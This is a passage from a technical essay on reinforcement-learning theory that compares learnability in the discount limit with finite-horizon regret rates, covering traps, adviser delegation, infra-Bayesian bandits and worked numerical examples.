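Zamir and colleagues compare how long a run has to be before an algorithm reaches the best possible rate. The only earlier computationally efficient algorithm to reach that rate needs on the order of H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Their own algorithm needs on the order of H²S³A steps if the agent doesn't know H in advance. With H = 10, ten states and two actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the required run falls from about 10⁵⁶ steps to 200,000,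 or to 20,000 if the agent knows H.

*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) ties the discount to the amount of data instead of the length of a run. A simulator provides n sample outcomes for every action in every state, and the algorithm plans in the environment it estimates from them. The discounted optimum can miss the long-run average by up to H divided by the horizon, so the horizon has to grow with n. Zurek and Chen let it grow as √n, and the error in the average reward then shrinks as 1/√n, the best possible rate.

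The constant in their theorem is 802, which they did not try to optimize. With ten states, ten actions, H = 10 and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem needs about 7 billion samples for each action in each state to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. The horizon is then about 80,000 steps. Since the simulator can start from any state, the result also doesn't count any reward the agent would lose while gathering the data.

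*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the reduction to agents that plan for the worst case among a set of possible environments. It gives separate algorithms for known and unknown H.

In this work, γ is a tool for reaching an undiscounted goal, while in Kosoy's definition it is part of the goal. But the resulting algorithms still form policy families, since γ = 1 − 1/T gives a different policy for each run length. Unlike Kosoy's definition, both Zamir and colleagues and Zurek and Chen require the environment to be weakly communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. The two buttons violate this condition. The best long-run average is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, so the variation in V* is as large as the horizon, and with γ = 1 − 1/T the first term of Zamir and colleagues'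 inequality would be T, the most that the agent could lose.

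## What the limit alone leaves open

Learnability does not constrain what a policy family does at any particular discount factor. If a family learns a class, we can choose any γ₀ below 1 and replace the family's policy at every discount below γ₀ with the worst one available. The new family still learns the class, because the limit depends only on discounts close to 1.

For example, suppose the bird tries lever B once if its horizon is longer than a billion steps, and never tries it otherwise. If lever B always gives a seed, the bird's regret is 0.5 at every horizon up to a billion and 0 at every longer one. By the definition, this family learns both possibilities.

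A family of agents can satisfy a limit in the discount even if it does badly at every discount up to some fixed value below 1, just as an agent can satisfy a limit in time after wasting any finite number of steps. The discount case can be worse for an agent with a single discount factor. An agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps can still act well afterwards, but in the family above, the bird with γ = 0.9999 never tries lever B.

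Requiring a rate doesn't exclude such families unless the constant is also specified. If the bird always tried lever B once, its regret would be at most 0.5(1 − γ). The altered family's regret is also of order 1 − γ, but with a constant of 500 million, so the bound is uninformative until the horizon is longer than a billion steps.

This family of policies is contrived, but a Bayes-optimal bird behaves the same way if its prior gives lever B only a one-in-a-billion chance of always paying. So requiring the policies to be Bayes-optimal for some prior that excludes nothing doesn't solve the problem either.

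### Adding hypotheses one at a time

By Proposition 2 of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are. The proof makes long delays easy to see. We can list the hypotheses as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on.

1. For each n, some policy family learns the first n hypotheses. Its regret tends to 0 in each of them, and there are only n, so beyond some discount γₙ its regret is below 1/n in all of them at once.

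2. Raise the thresholds where necessary, so that they increase and tend to 1. Between γₙ and γₙ₊₁, use the policies of the nth family.

3. For a hypothesis μₖ and a tolerance ε, choose an n that is at least k and at least 1/ε. At every discount above γₙ, the agent follows a family that covers μₖ with regret below 1/n, and so below ε.

The hot stove shows where the thresholds can lie. As before, a burn gives a reward of 0, leaving the stove alone gives 0.5, and gold gives 1. In one hypothesis, the stove never makes gold. For each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is another hypothesis in which the stove burns the agent k times and gives gold at every later touch. Let the nth policy touch the stove until it makes gold or has burned the agent n times. If the stove never makes gold, the policy's regret is 0.5(1 − γⁿ), which has to be below 1/n.

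| Burns the agent will accept | Horizon at which it starts to accept them | Share of that horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 22% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.0002% |

At a horizon of 100,000 steps, this agent gives up after 447 burns. If the stove makes gold after 1,000, the agent's regret is 0.49, although another 553 burns would have taken only about half a percent of its horizon. With a tolerance that shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the thresholds would come earlier, but there would be more burns when there is no gold.

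One remote hypothesis can also delay all the later ones. Suppose that a stove needing 10¹⁰⁰ burns is near the top of the list. At horizons a few times longer than that, the burns take up much of the time, and no policy does well both if the gold exists and if it doesn't. Regret must be low at every discount above the threshold γₙ, so once 1/n is small enough, γₙ must correspond to a horizon longer than these. A stove that needs only 50 burns is then delayed too if it comes later on the list.

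The proof in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* partly avoids this. At each discount, Matolcsi takes the largest n for which the nth family has regret below 1/n at that discount, regardless of its regret at higher discounts. At a horizon of a million steps, the agent can then ignore the remote stove, whose gold would be worth almost nothing to it. But neither proof limits how long the horizon may have to be before the agent takes a given hypothesis into account.

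### Convergence one environment at a time

Learnability requires only that regret tend to 0 in each environment separately. Regret converges uniformly over a class if its highest value across the environments tends to 0, so that beyond some single horizon it is below, say, 0.01 in all of them. For a finite class the two conditions are the same, since a horizon long enough for the slowest environment is long enough for the rest. The regret of the explore-then-commit agent also converges uniformly, because its bound holds for every gap between the arms. The class of stoves is learnable, but no policy family's regret converges uniformly on it, because at every horizon some stove needs about a third of that horizon to make gold.

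Learning theorists have studied the same distinction for classifiers, which learn to label new examples from labelled ones. The standard theory, PAC learning, bounds the error after n examples for the worst data source consistent with the class of classifiers. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) instead fix the source and ask how fast the error falls. They call a rate universal if it holds for every source, with constants that may depend on the source.

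One example is a finite class of 100 classifiers, one of which is always right, where the learner picks any classifier that fits all the examples so far. If every wrong classifier errs at least 10% of the time, the chance that one of them survives is below 1% after 88 examples. If the best wrong classifier errs 0.1% of the time, it takes 9,206 examples to guarantee the same bound. The error falls exponentially in both cases, but the constants differ by a factor of about a hundred.

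Bousquet and colleagues prove that for any class with at least three classifiers, the best universal rate is exponential, proportional to 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. In the last case the error still tends to 0 for every source, but for any learner and any rate, however slow, there is a source for which the error falls no faster than that rate. We therefore can't predict when the error will become small. By contrast, *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) cites a result that infinitely many rates are possible when the learner predicts numbers and the loss is the absolute error.

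The case for universal rates is that in practice the data source stays the same as the learner collects more data, whereas the worst case in PAC learning can be a different source for each n. This defence is weaker for agents, because a learner whose classifier does badly on test data can collect more examples, but an agent with γ = 0.9999 can't become more patient without changing what it is trying to achieve. The agent also can't measure its regret, because it doesn't know how much reward the best policy would have got.

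### From prediction to action

In inductive inference, a learner answers a series of yes-or-no questions, sees the right answer after each, and tries to make only finitely many mistakes, though the number may depend on which hypothesis is true. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) proves that a learner can succeed exactly when the hypothesis class is a countable union of online-learnable classes. A class is online-learnable if, for some fixed d, a learner can make at most d mistakes whichever member of the class is true.

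To show that such a union is enough, Lu runs the best learner for each class in parallel. At each step, the combined learner copies the one with the lowest sum of its mistakes so far and its place on the list. If the truth lies in class k, whose limit is d mistakes, that class's learner never has a sum above d + k. The combined learner therefore copies only the first d + k learners, each for at most d + k mistakes, so it makes at most (d + k)² mistakes in all. This bound is 64 for the third class if its limit is 5, and over a trillion for the millionth class.

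Conversely, if a learner makes finitely many mistakes under every hypothesis, we can group the hypotheses by the maximum number of mistakes it makes under each. This gives countably many groups, each with a single bound on the number of mistakes.

Most of the converse carries over to agents. Suppose a policy family learns a class, and let group n contain the environments in the class where the family's regret stays below a fixed tolerance ε at every horizon of n steps or more. Every environment in the class then belongs to some group. The class is therefore a countable union of groups, each with a single horizon beyond which regret is below ε for all members, though the groups may be different for each ε.

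The other half fails, because each of the two button environments is learnable but the pair isn't. When Lu's learner copies the learner for the wrong class, it gets only one answer wrong, and the right answer shows how every other learner would have done. An agent, by contrast, sees only the results of its own actions, and its first action may be irreversible. So Proposition 2 has to assume that the finite subsets are learnable. The proof also works for a countable list of larger groups if, for every n, some family converges uniformly over the first n groups together.

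Seeing only the results of one's own actions is less of an obstacle when those actions have no lasting effects. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice and afterward sees only the reward of the action it took. *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* (2023) shows that with finitely many actions, the agent can learn under conditions just as general as if it saw the reward of every action.

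*Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (Hira, Boone and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of convergence can differ for agents. Each arm has a hidden state that can change even when the agent doesn't pull it, and regret compares the agent with one that always pulls the best arm. The agent may have to pull an arm many times in a row before it can tell what the arm is worth, and it doesn't know how many.

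Their algorithm's total loss on any single bandit grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of steps T. Yet for every algorithm and every T, the worst-case loss over all bandits is at least 11T/4800, or about 2,300 rewards in a million steps. If the agent knows a limit D on how much an arm's starting state can affect its total reward, the worst-case loss falls to the order of D√(T log T), ignoring its dependence on the number of arms. The average loss per step then converges to zero uniformly over all bandits within that limit.

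Uniform bounds also exist for environments with traps, but only under a more lenient measure. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) consider N arbitrary environments at a fixed discount and count the steps at which the agent's future value is more than ε below the best possible from that point. Their algorithm keeps a list of plausible environments. It explores while some policy has different values in these environments, and removes those whose reward predictions turn out wrong.

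With values scaled between 0 and 1, the number of bad steps is at most of order N/ε² horizons, up to logarithmic factors. For two environments and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 200 horizons before constants, so the bound allows every step in the first horizon to be bad. As with asymptotic optimality in time, an agent that has gone to Hell counts as optimal. Lattimore and colleagues concede that in some classes the best way to minimize this count is to enter a trap immediately, and they call this a failure of the criterion.

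The bound extends to infinite classes that a finite number of environments approximate closely enough. The distance between two environments is the largest difference between a policy's values in them, over all policies and histories. Without such an approximation there may be no finite bound, and there is none for the class of all computable environments.

For prediction, a good prior can rule out long delays. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, points out that earlier optimality results for Bayesian predictors left open the possibility that every such predictor is grossly suboptimal "before infinity". He proves that for any class and any predictor, there is a Bayesian predictor whose total loss after n observations exceeds the other's by at most about 8 log n, for every n and every member of the class. After a million observations, the excess is at most about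 160 bits, apart from lower-order terms.

Ryabko doesn't give a general way to find the prior. He also warns that the obvious construction, averaging the predictors with the best worst case for each n, can produce the worst possible predictor. A policy family can include the best policy for each horizon, but merging those policies into one agent is a separate problem, even when actions have no consequences.

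### Hypotheses that mention the discount

Matolcsi had a practical reason to want hypotheses that refer to γ. An agent with incomplete models may know that the stove burns it, but if enough good things happen that none of its models explain, the guarantee that it will avoid the stove no longer applies. A natural repair is a model in which the stove always burns the agent and its average loss from everything else does not exceed some amount.

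It is hard to choose the period over which to average. If the period is a fixed number of steps, no such model fits an environment whose runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer. If it is the agent's whole life, weighted by the discount, the model depends on γ. Matolcsi rejects this dependence because it would also allow the stove that burns the agent for half its life before making gold, which no agent can test without losing much of its reward, however long its horizon.

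The restriction is closely connected to uniform convergence. Suppose a hypothesis can consist of a different environment from a class at each γ. A policy family learns all such hypotheses exactly when its regret converges uniformly over the class. If it doesn't, choosing a nearly worst environment at each γ gives a hypothesis that the family fails to learn. For example, the stove that burns for half a lifetime is the 50-burn stove at a horizon of 100 steps and the 5,000-burn stove at 10,000. Both belong to the learnable class of fixed stoves.

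Keeping hypotheses fixed therefore makes the limit easier to reach, but it doesn't remove such stoves from the world of an agent with a fixed γ. Suppose the agent knows that the stove either never makes gold or makes it after 5,000 burns. Let x be γ⁵⁰⁰⁰, the share of the discount weight that remains after the burns. If x is 0.5 or less, the gold comes too late to be worth the burns, so the agent can leave the stove alone without regret. If x is more than 0.5, and the agent commits to the burns with probability q, its regret is

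0.5q(1 − x) if there is no gold, and (1 − q)(x − 0.5) if there is.

The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at (1 − x)(x − 0.5)/x. Starting later or taking breaks from the stove doesn't reduce it further.

| Horizon | Lowest possible worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.069 |
| 14,400 | 0.086 |
| 50,000 | 0.043 |
| 500,000 | 0.005 |

The pair is learnable, and the last rows show regret falling towards 0. But an agent whose horizon is 10,000 or 14,400 steps can't benefit from that. It faces a gamble, just as it would with a trap, and a slightly more patient agent may do worse. People face many decisions like this, such as whether to spend ten years training for a profession that may not suit them.

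Another of Matolcsi's examples shows that an agent can make this kind of mistake repeatedly. The observations spell out a Morse code message promising a long run of good observations if the agent keeps taking an action that incurs loss until a certain step. The promise is false, and a new message follows with a later step. Each hypothesis the agent considers has a fixed step and no permanent consequences, so the class is learnable. The true environment, with its endless false promises, isn't in the class.

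With a suitable prior, the Bayes-optimal agent believes each new message, because its other hypotheses make such messages very unlikely. It stops only when the promised reward is too far away to outweigh the loss, which happens after a fixed fraction of its expected lifespan. Its regret therefore doesn't vanish as γ approaches 1. Matolcsi admits that the prior is contrived, and doubts that one favouring simple hypotheses would have the same problem.

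### The comparison with running time

Kosoy defends starting with the limit by comparing it to the study of running time in computer science, where the analysis of particular input sizes also comes later. Computer scientists accept the same kind of loophole, since a program that wastes a year on every input below some size has the same asymptotic running time as one that doesn't.

But a running time of order n² is a rate. Learnability alone is closer to a proof that a program always finishes, which is useful but isn't what people usually mean by time complexity. Running time is also normally a worst case over all inputs of a given size, so it is uniform in a way that learnability isn't. A programmer can also time a program on the inputs that matter, while measuring regret requires knowing the environment.

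Asymptotic rankings can also favour the wrong learner. Hira and colleagues' algorithm isn't given D, so it uses a guess f(t) that grows without limit as the number of steps t increases. Its long-run loss is of order f(T)² log T, which favours a guess that grows as slowly as possible. But the algorithm's estimates are unreliable until the guess exceeds D.

If D is 10 and the guess is the natural logarithm of t, the guess takes about 22,000 steps to reach D. If the guess is the logarithm of the logarithm of t, the loss eventually grows more slowly, but the unreliable period before the guess reaches D lasts about 10⁹⁵⁶⁶ steps. No choice gives the best asymptotic rate, because a guess that grows more slowly always improves it. Hira and colleagues' bound includes the loss from the early period as a separate term, which the rate alone would omit.

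A negative result in the limit doesn't rule out low regret at a fixed γ either. Suppose the two buttons have no effect until a million steps after the agent presses one. The pair of environments is still unlearnable, because at long enough horizons almost all the reward depends on the choice. At γ = 0.9999, though, the choice affects less than 10⁻⁴³ of the total discount weight, so the agent can press either button with almost no regret.

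Unlearnability rules out any regret bound that tends to 0 in every environment of the class, whatever its rate and constants. This supports Kosoy's order of work, since there is no point in looking for a convergence rate if no such bound exists. For a learnable class, an analysis at a fixed discount must still establish how regret depends on features of the environment, such as the 5,000 burns or the limit D, and whether the agent's horizon is long enough for them.

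## The rates that have been proved

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can delegate individual decisions to an adviser, which makes some classes of environments with traps learnable. Kosoy proves that regret falls at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4), up to a constant factor, so the total loss over a horizon T is at most of order T^(3/4). The agent typically consults the adviser only about T^(1/4) times.

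### An adviser that avoids traps

The agent faces one of N Markov decision processes, which share finite sets of states and actions and a known reward function. Whenever it delegates a step, it sees what the adviser did. Each hypothesis therefore specifies both how the environment responds to actions and how the adviser behaves in each state.

Kosoy calls an adviser ε-sane if, in every state, it never takes a trap action and takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε. A human adviser with even a tiny chance of taking a trap action by mistake is therefore not ε-sane. Kosoy's 2017 post allowed such mistakes, as long as they became rarer at longer horizons.

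The condition on optimal actions is much weaker. A bandit has no traps, so an adviser that picks one of ten arms at random is ε-sane for any ε below 10%. If an agent always delegates to this adviser, its regret doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1, so the agent has to learn to do better than its adviser.

The assumption about the adviser removes the problem of traps. Suppose that the agent faces the two buttons with no time limit, and that each time it delegates, the adviser presses the right button (A in environment X, B in environment Y) with probability 10% and otherwise waits, so it never presses the wrong one. The agent needs ten delegations on average to get a button pressed, so it loses about nine steps of reward whatever the horizon. Without the adviser, no policy family can learn this pair of environments.

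Kosoy argues that avoiding traps always requires prior knowledge, and that people have this knowledge for any task they can do. But that knowledge is often complex and partly intuitive, so it may be easier to pass on by advising the agent than by writing a mathematical specification.

The algorithm is a variant of Thompson sampling:

1. At the start of each interval of L steps, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and begins to follow that hypothesis's long-run optimal policy.

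2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, none of them makes the action a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.

3. After each step, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this includes the one it was following, it takes any action it knows to be safe until the interval ends, and delegates when there is none.

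Discarding hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Otherwise, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could make it delegate the same decision again and again.

### Balancing the error terms

Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the agent's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, by a constant times

ηN + t/L + √((1 − γ)L ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)L ln N / η²)(1/ε + A).

Here A is the number of actions, and t measures how much reward a mistake can cost if it isn't fatal. Each term comes from a different kind of loss:

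- **ηN:** The agent may discard the true hypothesis. The probability of this is at most ηN, and the proof then counts all the reward as lost.

- **t/L:** At the end of an interval, the agent may be in a worse state than the right policy would have reached. Because it has avoided traps, this costs at most about t rewards, or (1 − γ)t after normalization. A horizon contains about 1/((1 − γ)L) intervals, and multiplying the two gives t/L.

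- **√((1 − γ)L ln N / η):** The agent loses reward while it follows a wrong hypothesis, but the rewards also tell it something about which hypothesis is true. If it loses x per step on average, it gains at least about 2ηx² of information per interval. It can't gain more than ln N in total, since that was its uncertainty at the start. Over 1/((1 − γ)L) intervals, x is therefore at most about √((1 − γ)L ln N / (2η)).

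- **The last term:** The agent delegates only when the hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so each delegation yields information of order ηε or more. The expected number of delegations is then at most of order ln N/(ηε). The proof counts any interval with a delegation as entirely lost, which costs (1 − γ)L each time. Another factor of 1/η comes from a comparison with an agent that has drawn the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at least η.

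Lowering the threshold η reduces the first term, and lengthening the intervals reduces the second, but both changes increase the last two. Kosoy sets η to the order of (1 − γ)^(1/4) and L to the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Then (1 − γ)L is of order (1 − γ)^(3/4). Dividing this by η and taking the square root gives (1 − γ)^(1/4), and so does dividing it by η², so all four terms are of order (1 − γ)^(1/4).

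No other choice of η and L improves the exponent of this bound. If we multiply the square of the first term by the second and last terms, η and L cancel, leaving a constant times 1 − γ. At least one of these three terms must therefore be of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) or larger.

With all constants set to 1, the choice looks like this:

| Horizon T | Interval L | Threshold η | Regret | Total loss | Delegations |
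|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10³ | 10 |
| 10⁸ | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 10¹² | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10⁹ | 1,000 |

The theorem bounds the probability of more than K delegations by a term of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) plus a term of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4)/K, but it doesn't bound the expected number of delegations. With the constants in the table, an agent with a horizon of 10⁸ steps has at most a 2% chance of delegating more than 10,000 times. The first term, which doesn't depend on K, covers the case where the agent has discarded the true hypothesis, after which it might delegate any number of times.

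For an agent that never discards the true hypothesis, the proof bounds the expected number of delegations. With ten hypotheses, an ε of 10%, a threshold of 5% and fewer than ten actions, the bound is about 1,200.

A corollary extends the regret bound from the average to every hypothesis, which multiplies the bound by another factor of N, so the constant grows slightly faster than N^(3/2). The theorem holds at any single discount factor γ above every environment's Blackwell threshold, the value beyond which the set of optimal actions stops changing. It covers only finitely many hypotheses, and Kosoy left bounds in terms of states and actions to future work.

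### Single runs without traps

In 2019 Kosoy also derived bounds for agents without an adviser, in environments without traps. For deterministic environments, the regret was at most of order √(1 − γ) if the environment reset at regular intervals. The bound for a single run without resets was weaker, of order (1 − γ)^(1/3), which makes the total loss at most of order T^(2/3), where T = 1/(1 − γ).

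The terms of the delegation theorem suggest why resets improve the rate so much. Without traps, the agent doesn't need to delegate. If η can also stay fixed, the terms that still depend on γ or L are t/L and √((1 − γ)L). With intervals of length (1 − γ)^(−1/3), both are of order (1 − γ)^(1/3). If the environment resets after every interval, t/L disappears, because a bad final state no longer matters. The intervals can then stay short, so the regret is of order √(1 − γ).

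Kosoy's attempts to extend the deterministic bound to random environments gave even lower exponents. A method that Osband and Van Roy had published in 2014 worked better. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the observations well and limits how often they can still disagree about what happens next. With this method, Kosoy proved that some policy family has an average regret of order

√((1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))),

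for random environments in a single run. The total loss is of order √(T ln T). The constant depends on the bias span, which measures how much the starting state can matter, and on three dimensions of the hypothesis class, but not directly on the number of states:

- The local dimension is the number of independent directions in which the hypotheses' predictions can vary, for any one state and action.

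- The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of state-action pairs on which each pair could still surprise the agent. This means that two hypotheses can nearly agree on all the earlier pairs and still disagree about the next one.

- The Minkowski–Bouligand dimension describes how quickly the number of hypotheses needed to approximate the class grows as the approximation becomes finer. It is 0 for a finite class.

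Suppose an agent considers ten hypotheses about a world with a million states. The local dimension is at most 10, and the eluder dimension is at most 45, the number of pairs of hypotheses. Together the dimensions contribute a factor of at most 10 × √45, or about 67. This limit would be the same for a world with a billion states.

But the local dimension can be very large. Suppose the world has 20 cells, each on or off, and all of them can change at random at every step. If the probabilities can take any values, the local dimension is 2²⁰, or about a million. Kosoy later noticed that splitting each step into 20 smaller ones that settle one cell at a time avoids this. Each small step has only two possible results, so the local dimension is at most 2.

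Kosoy states this theorem only as a bound on a limit superior. As γ approaches 1, the regret divided by the expression above, including the bias span and the dimensions, has a limit superior of at most C. This means that the ratio eventually stays below any given number larger than C, but the theorem doesn't give the horizon length at which this begins. Kosoy notes that the proof also gives a bound at a fixed γ, but that its form is somewhat convoluted.

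The theorem also requires every state to have the same long-run value. This excludes environments with traps and also some without them. For example, if an unavoidable coin flip sends the agent to Heaven or Hell, no action is a trap, but the two states have different long-run values.

The bound applies to regret averaged over a prior. For a finite class, dividing the bound by an environment's prior weight gives a bound for that environment. If the class is a continuum, regret may still be high in some environments at any given γ, although the total prior weight of those environments must tend to 0 as γ approaches 1.

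### The best possible exponent

Bandit problems limit how good a rate can be. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), includes the standard lower bound for rewards between −1 and 1. With K arms and N ≥ K rounds, every learner has expected regret of at least √(KN)/10 on some bandit. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is half as large.

With two arms, the hardest case is a gap of about 1/√N between their average rewards. Detecting a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² pulls, so the learner needs about N pulls, the whole run, to find the better arm. Meanwhile it loses about 1/√N on a large share of the rounds, for a total of order √N. The learner would find the better arm sooner if the gap were much larger, and would lose less reward on each pull of the worse arm if it were much smaller.

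To convert this to discounted regret, let N be the horizon T. In a bandit, the total loss over the first T steps is at most eT times the discounted regret. For every policy and every γ, there is therefore a bandit with

regret ≥ √(KT)/(20eT) = √(K(1 − γ))/(20e) ≈ 0.018√(K(1 − γ)).

With ten arms and γ = 0.9999, the lower bound on regret is about 0.0006, or six rewards over a horizon of 10,000 steps. Its constant is small, but the bound rules out any rate with an exponent of 1 − γ above 1/2 that holds for all K-armed bandits with a single constant.

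The hardest bandit depends on γ, because the gap between its best arm and the next best shrinks as the horizon grows. In any single bandit with a clear best arm, a good algorithm's total loss grows only as the logarithm of the horizon. The thesis also proves a logarithmic bound for some infra-bandits.

Kosoy's bound for single runs without traps thus matches the best possible exponent, apart from the logarithm. The delegation theorem, which has an exponent of only 1/4, may leave room for improvement. No bound of that form can have an exponent above 1/2, because a two-armed bandit with an adviser that chooses at random satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The paper doesn't show whether traps make an exponent below 1/2 unavoidable.

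### Bounds in a number of rounds

Since 2024, Kosoy's published regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners have been in terms of the number of rounds instead of a discount. Kosoy's thesis, published in shortened form as Kosoy (2025), is about infra-bandits, in which each arm has a convex set of outcome distributions and an adversary picks one from the chosen arm's set each round. When linear equations describe these sets, the total regret over N rounds is at most of order √N, up to logarithmic factors.

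The post *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* describes this work as a toy-model test of whether infra-Bayesian learners need too much data. The learners passed, since the exponent is the same as for ordinary bandits.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the approach to any problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome. One of its examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements well, but the robot can only narrow down a set of probabilities for the behaviour of the people around it, and that behaviour may depend on what the robot did earlier.

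They call a problem learnable if, for some p below 1, an algorithm has total regret of order Tᵖ over T rounds, in the worst case over all hypotheses. The algorithm may depend on T, so it is still a policy family. But this definition is stricter than vanishing regret, because the bound must hold uniformly over the class and average regret must fall as a power of the horizon. A learner whose total regret grows as T/ln T would meet Kosoy's original definition but not this one. Its average regret would be 0.07 after a million rounds and still 0.036 after a trillion. However, the constant in front of Tᵖ can be any size.

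To find out which problems are learnable in this sense, Appel and Kosoy adapt a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much reward a learner must risk in one round when it can't distinguish between hypotheses whose predictions differ by less than ε. If the coefficient shrinks as a power of ε, and the learner can estimate outcomes well enough, the problem is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, the problem is not learnable. Between these results, the exact exponent can remain uncertain:

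| Coefficient | Upper bound on regret, ignoring estimation | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The estimates come from an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions don't fit it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can profit forever, because its wealth can't exceed that total, so the market's predictions must come to fit the true hypothesis.

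An estimate can fit a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm's mean reward is at least 0.7, and the actual mean is 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but is too high. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, who profits when rewards are lower than predicted.

For linear bandits of the kind in Kosoy's thesis, the new bound is proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class rather than to its square. With ten dimensions, the bound is ten times smaller, and the number of rounds needed for a given average loss falls about a hundredfold, ignoring logarithms.

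The paper also covers Markov decision processes where an adversary picks each transition from a set, but only when every episode begins in the same state. With H steps per episode, S states and A actions, the total regret over T episodes is of order √(H²S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3) but depended less on the number of states. If both use the same reward scale, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 20 million for ten states and two actions.

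### The cost of computation

Appel and Kosoy don't address how much computation their algorithms need. *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* says there was still no computationally efficient algorithm for the robust version, probably only because nobody had got around to finding one. Kosoy and Pathak have since found one for a special case of linear bandits. But they also show that several small generalizations are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm.

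A simpler algorithm works in blocks of n rounds and pulls the same arm throughout each block. Averaging the outcomes leaves an error of about 1/√n, so the learner loses up to about T/√n over T rounds. It also loses up to n rounds' worth of reward whenever a block shows that its picture of the constraints was incomplete, but this happens only about log n times. Ignoring the logarithm, the two losses add up to n + T/√n. Setting n = T^(2/3) makes the two terms equal and gives a loss of order T^(2/3). The main algorithm reduces this to √T, up to logarithmic factors.

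Vanishing regret is too weak a requirement for efficient learning. Suppose a good learner needs 2ⁿ computing steps for a problem of size n. A second learner can act at random for the first 2ⁿ rounds while it does the calculation a little at a time, and then use the result. It never computes for long relative to the number of rounds so far. For any fixed n its average regret tends to 0, but for n = 50 it acts at random for about 10¹⁵ rounds.

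Kosoy and Pathak therefore require regret to be at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times T^(1−a), for some fixed a > 0. The learner that delays its calculation fails this test, because just before it starts to use the result, it has lost a fixed share of 2ⁿ rewards. For large n, that loss is more than any polynomial in n times 2^(n(1−a)).

### Three possible rates for predictions

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) determines all the possible worst-case rates for one kind of prediction problem. In each round, the learner predicts a set of possible answers and then sees one answer. For example, it may predict which symbols can come next in a computer file whose syntax it doesn't know. The prediction is a mistake if it leaves out the symbol that appears or includes one that the true syntax forbids.

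Over N rounds, the best achievable number of mistakes in the worst case is bounded by a constant, grows as √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N. The average number of mistakes per round therefore falls as 1/N, falls roughly as 1/√N, or doesn't fall at all. In ordinary online learning, where each question has one right answer, only the first and third cases occur.

A simple class has the middle rate. Suppose the answer to one question is always 1, and the answer to any other question can be 0 or 1 each time. The learner knows this, but not which question always has the answer 1. If N is 10,000, the learner can predict "0 or 1" for a question until it has seen that question answered with 1 a hundred times and never with 0. From then on, it predicts "only 1" for that question unless a 0 appears.

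This learner makes at most 100 mistakes on the secret question. It can make one mistake on any other question, but only after that question has come up 100 times, which can happen to at most 100 questions. The total is therefore at most 200, and Kosoy's lower bound shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100. The learner's waiting time depends on the number of rounds, as with a policy family.

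These results count mistakes instead of lost reward, and the predictions don't affect what happens next. But Kosoy shows that the same three rates hold for apple tasting, a similar problem with limited feedback. The learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

### From discount limits to finite runs

The main regret bounds are:

| Setting | Mistakes with lasting effects | Normalized regret | Total loss |
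|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation, single run | Allowed, but the adviser avoids traps | (1 − γ)^(1/4) | T^(3/4) |
| Deterministic environments, single run | Allowed, but no traps | (1 − γ)^(1/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Random environments, single run | Allowed, but no traps | √((1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))), in the limit | √(T ln T) |
| Robust linear bandits | None | about 1/√T | about √T |
| Robust Markov decision processes in episodes | Only within an episode | about 1/√T | about √T |

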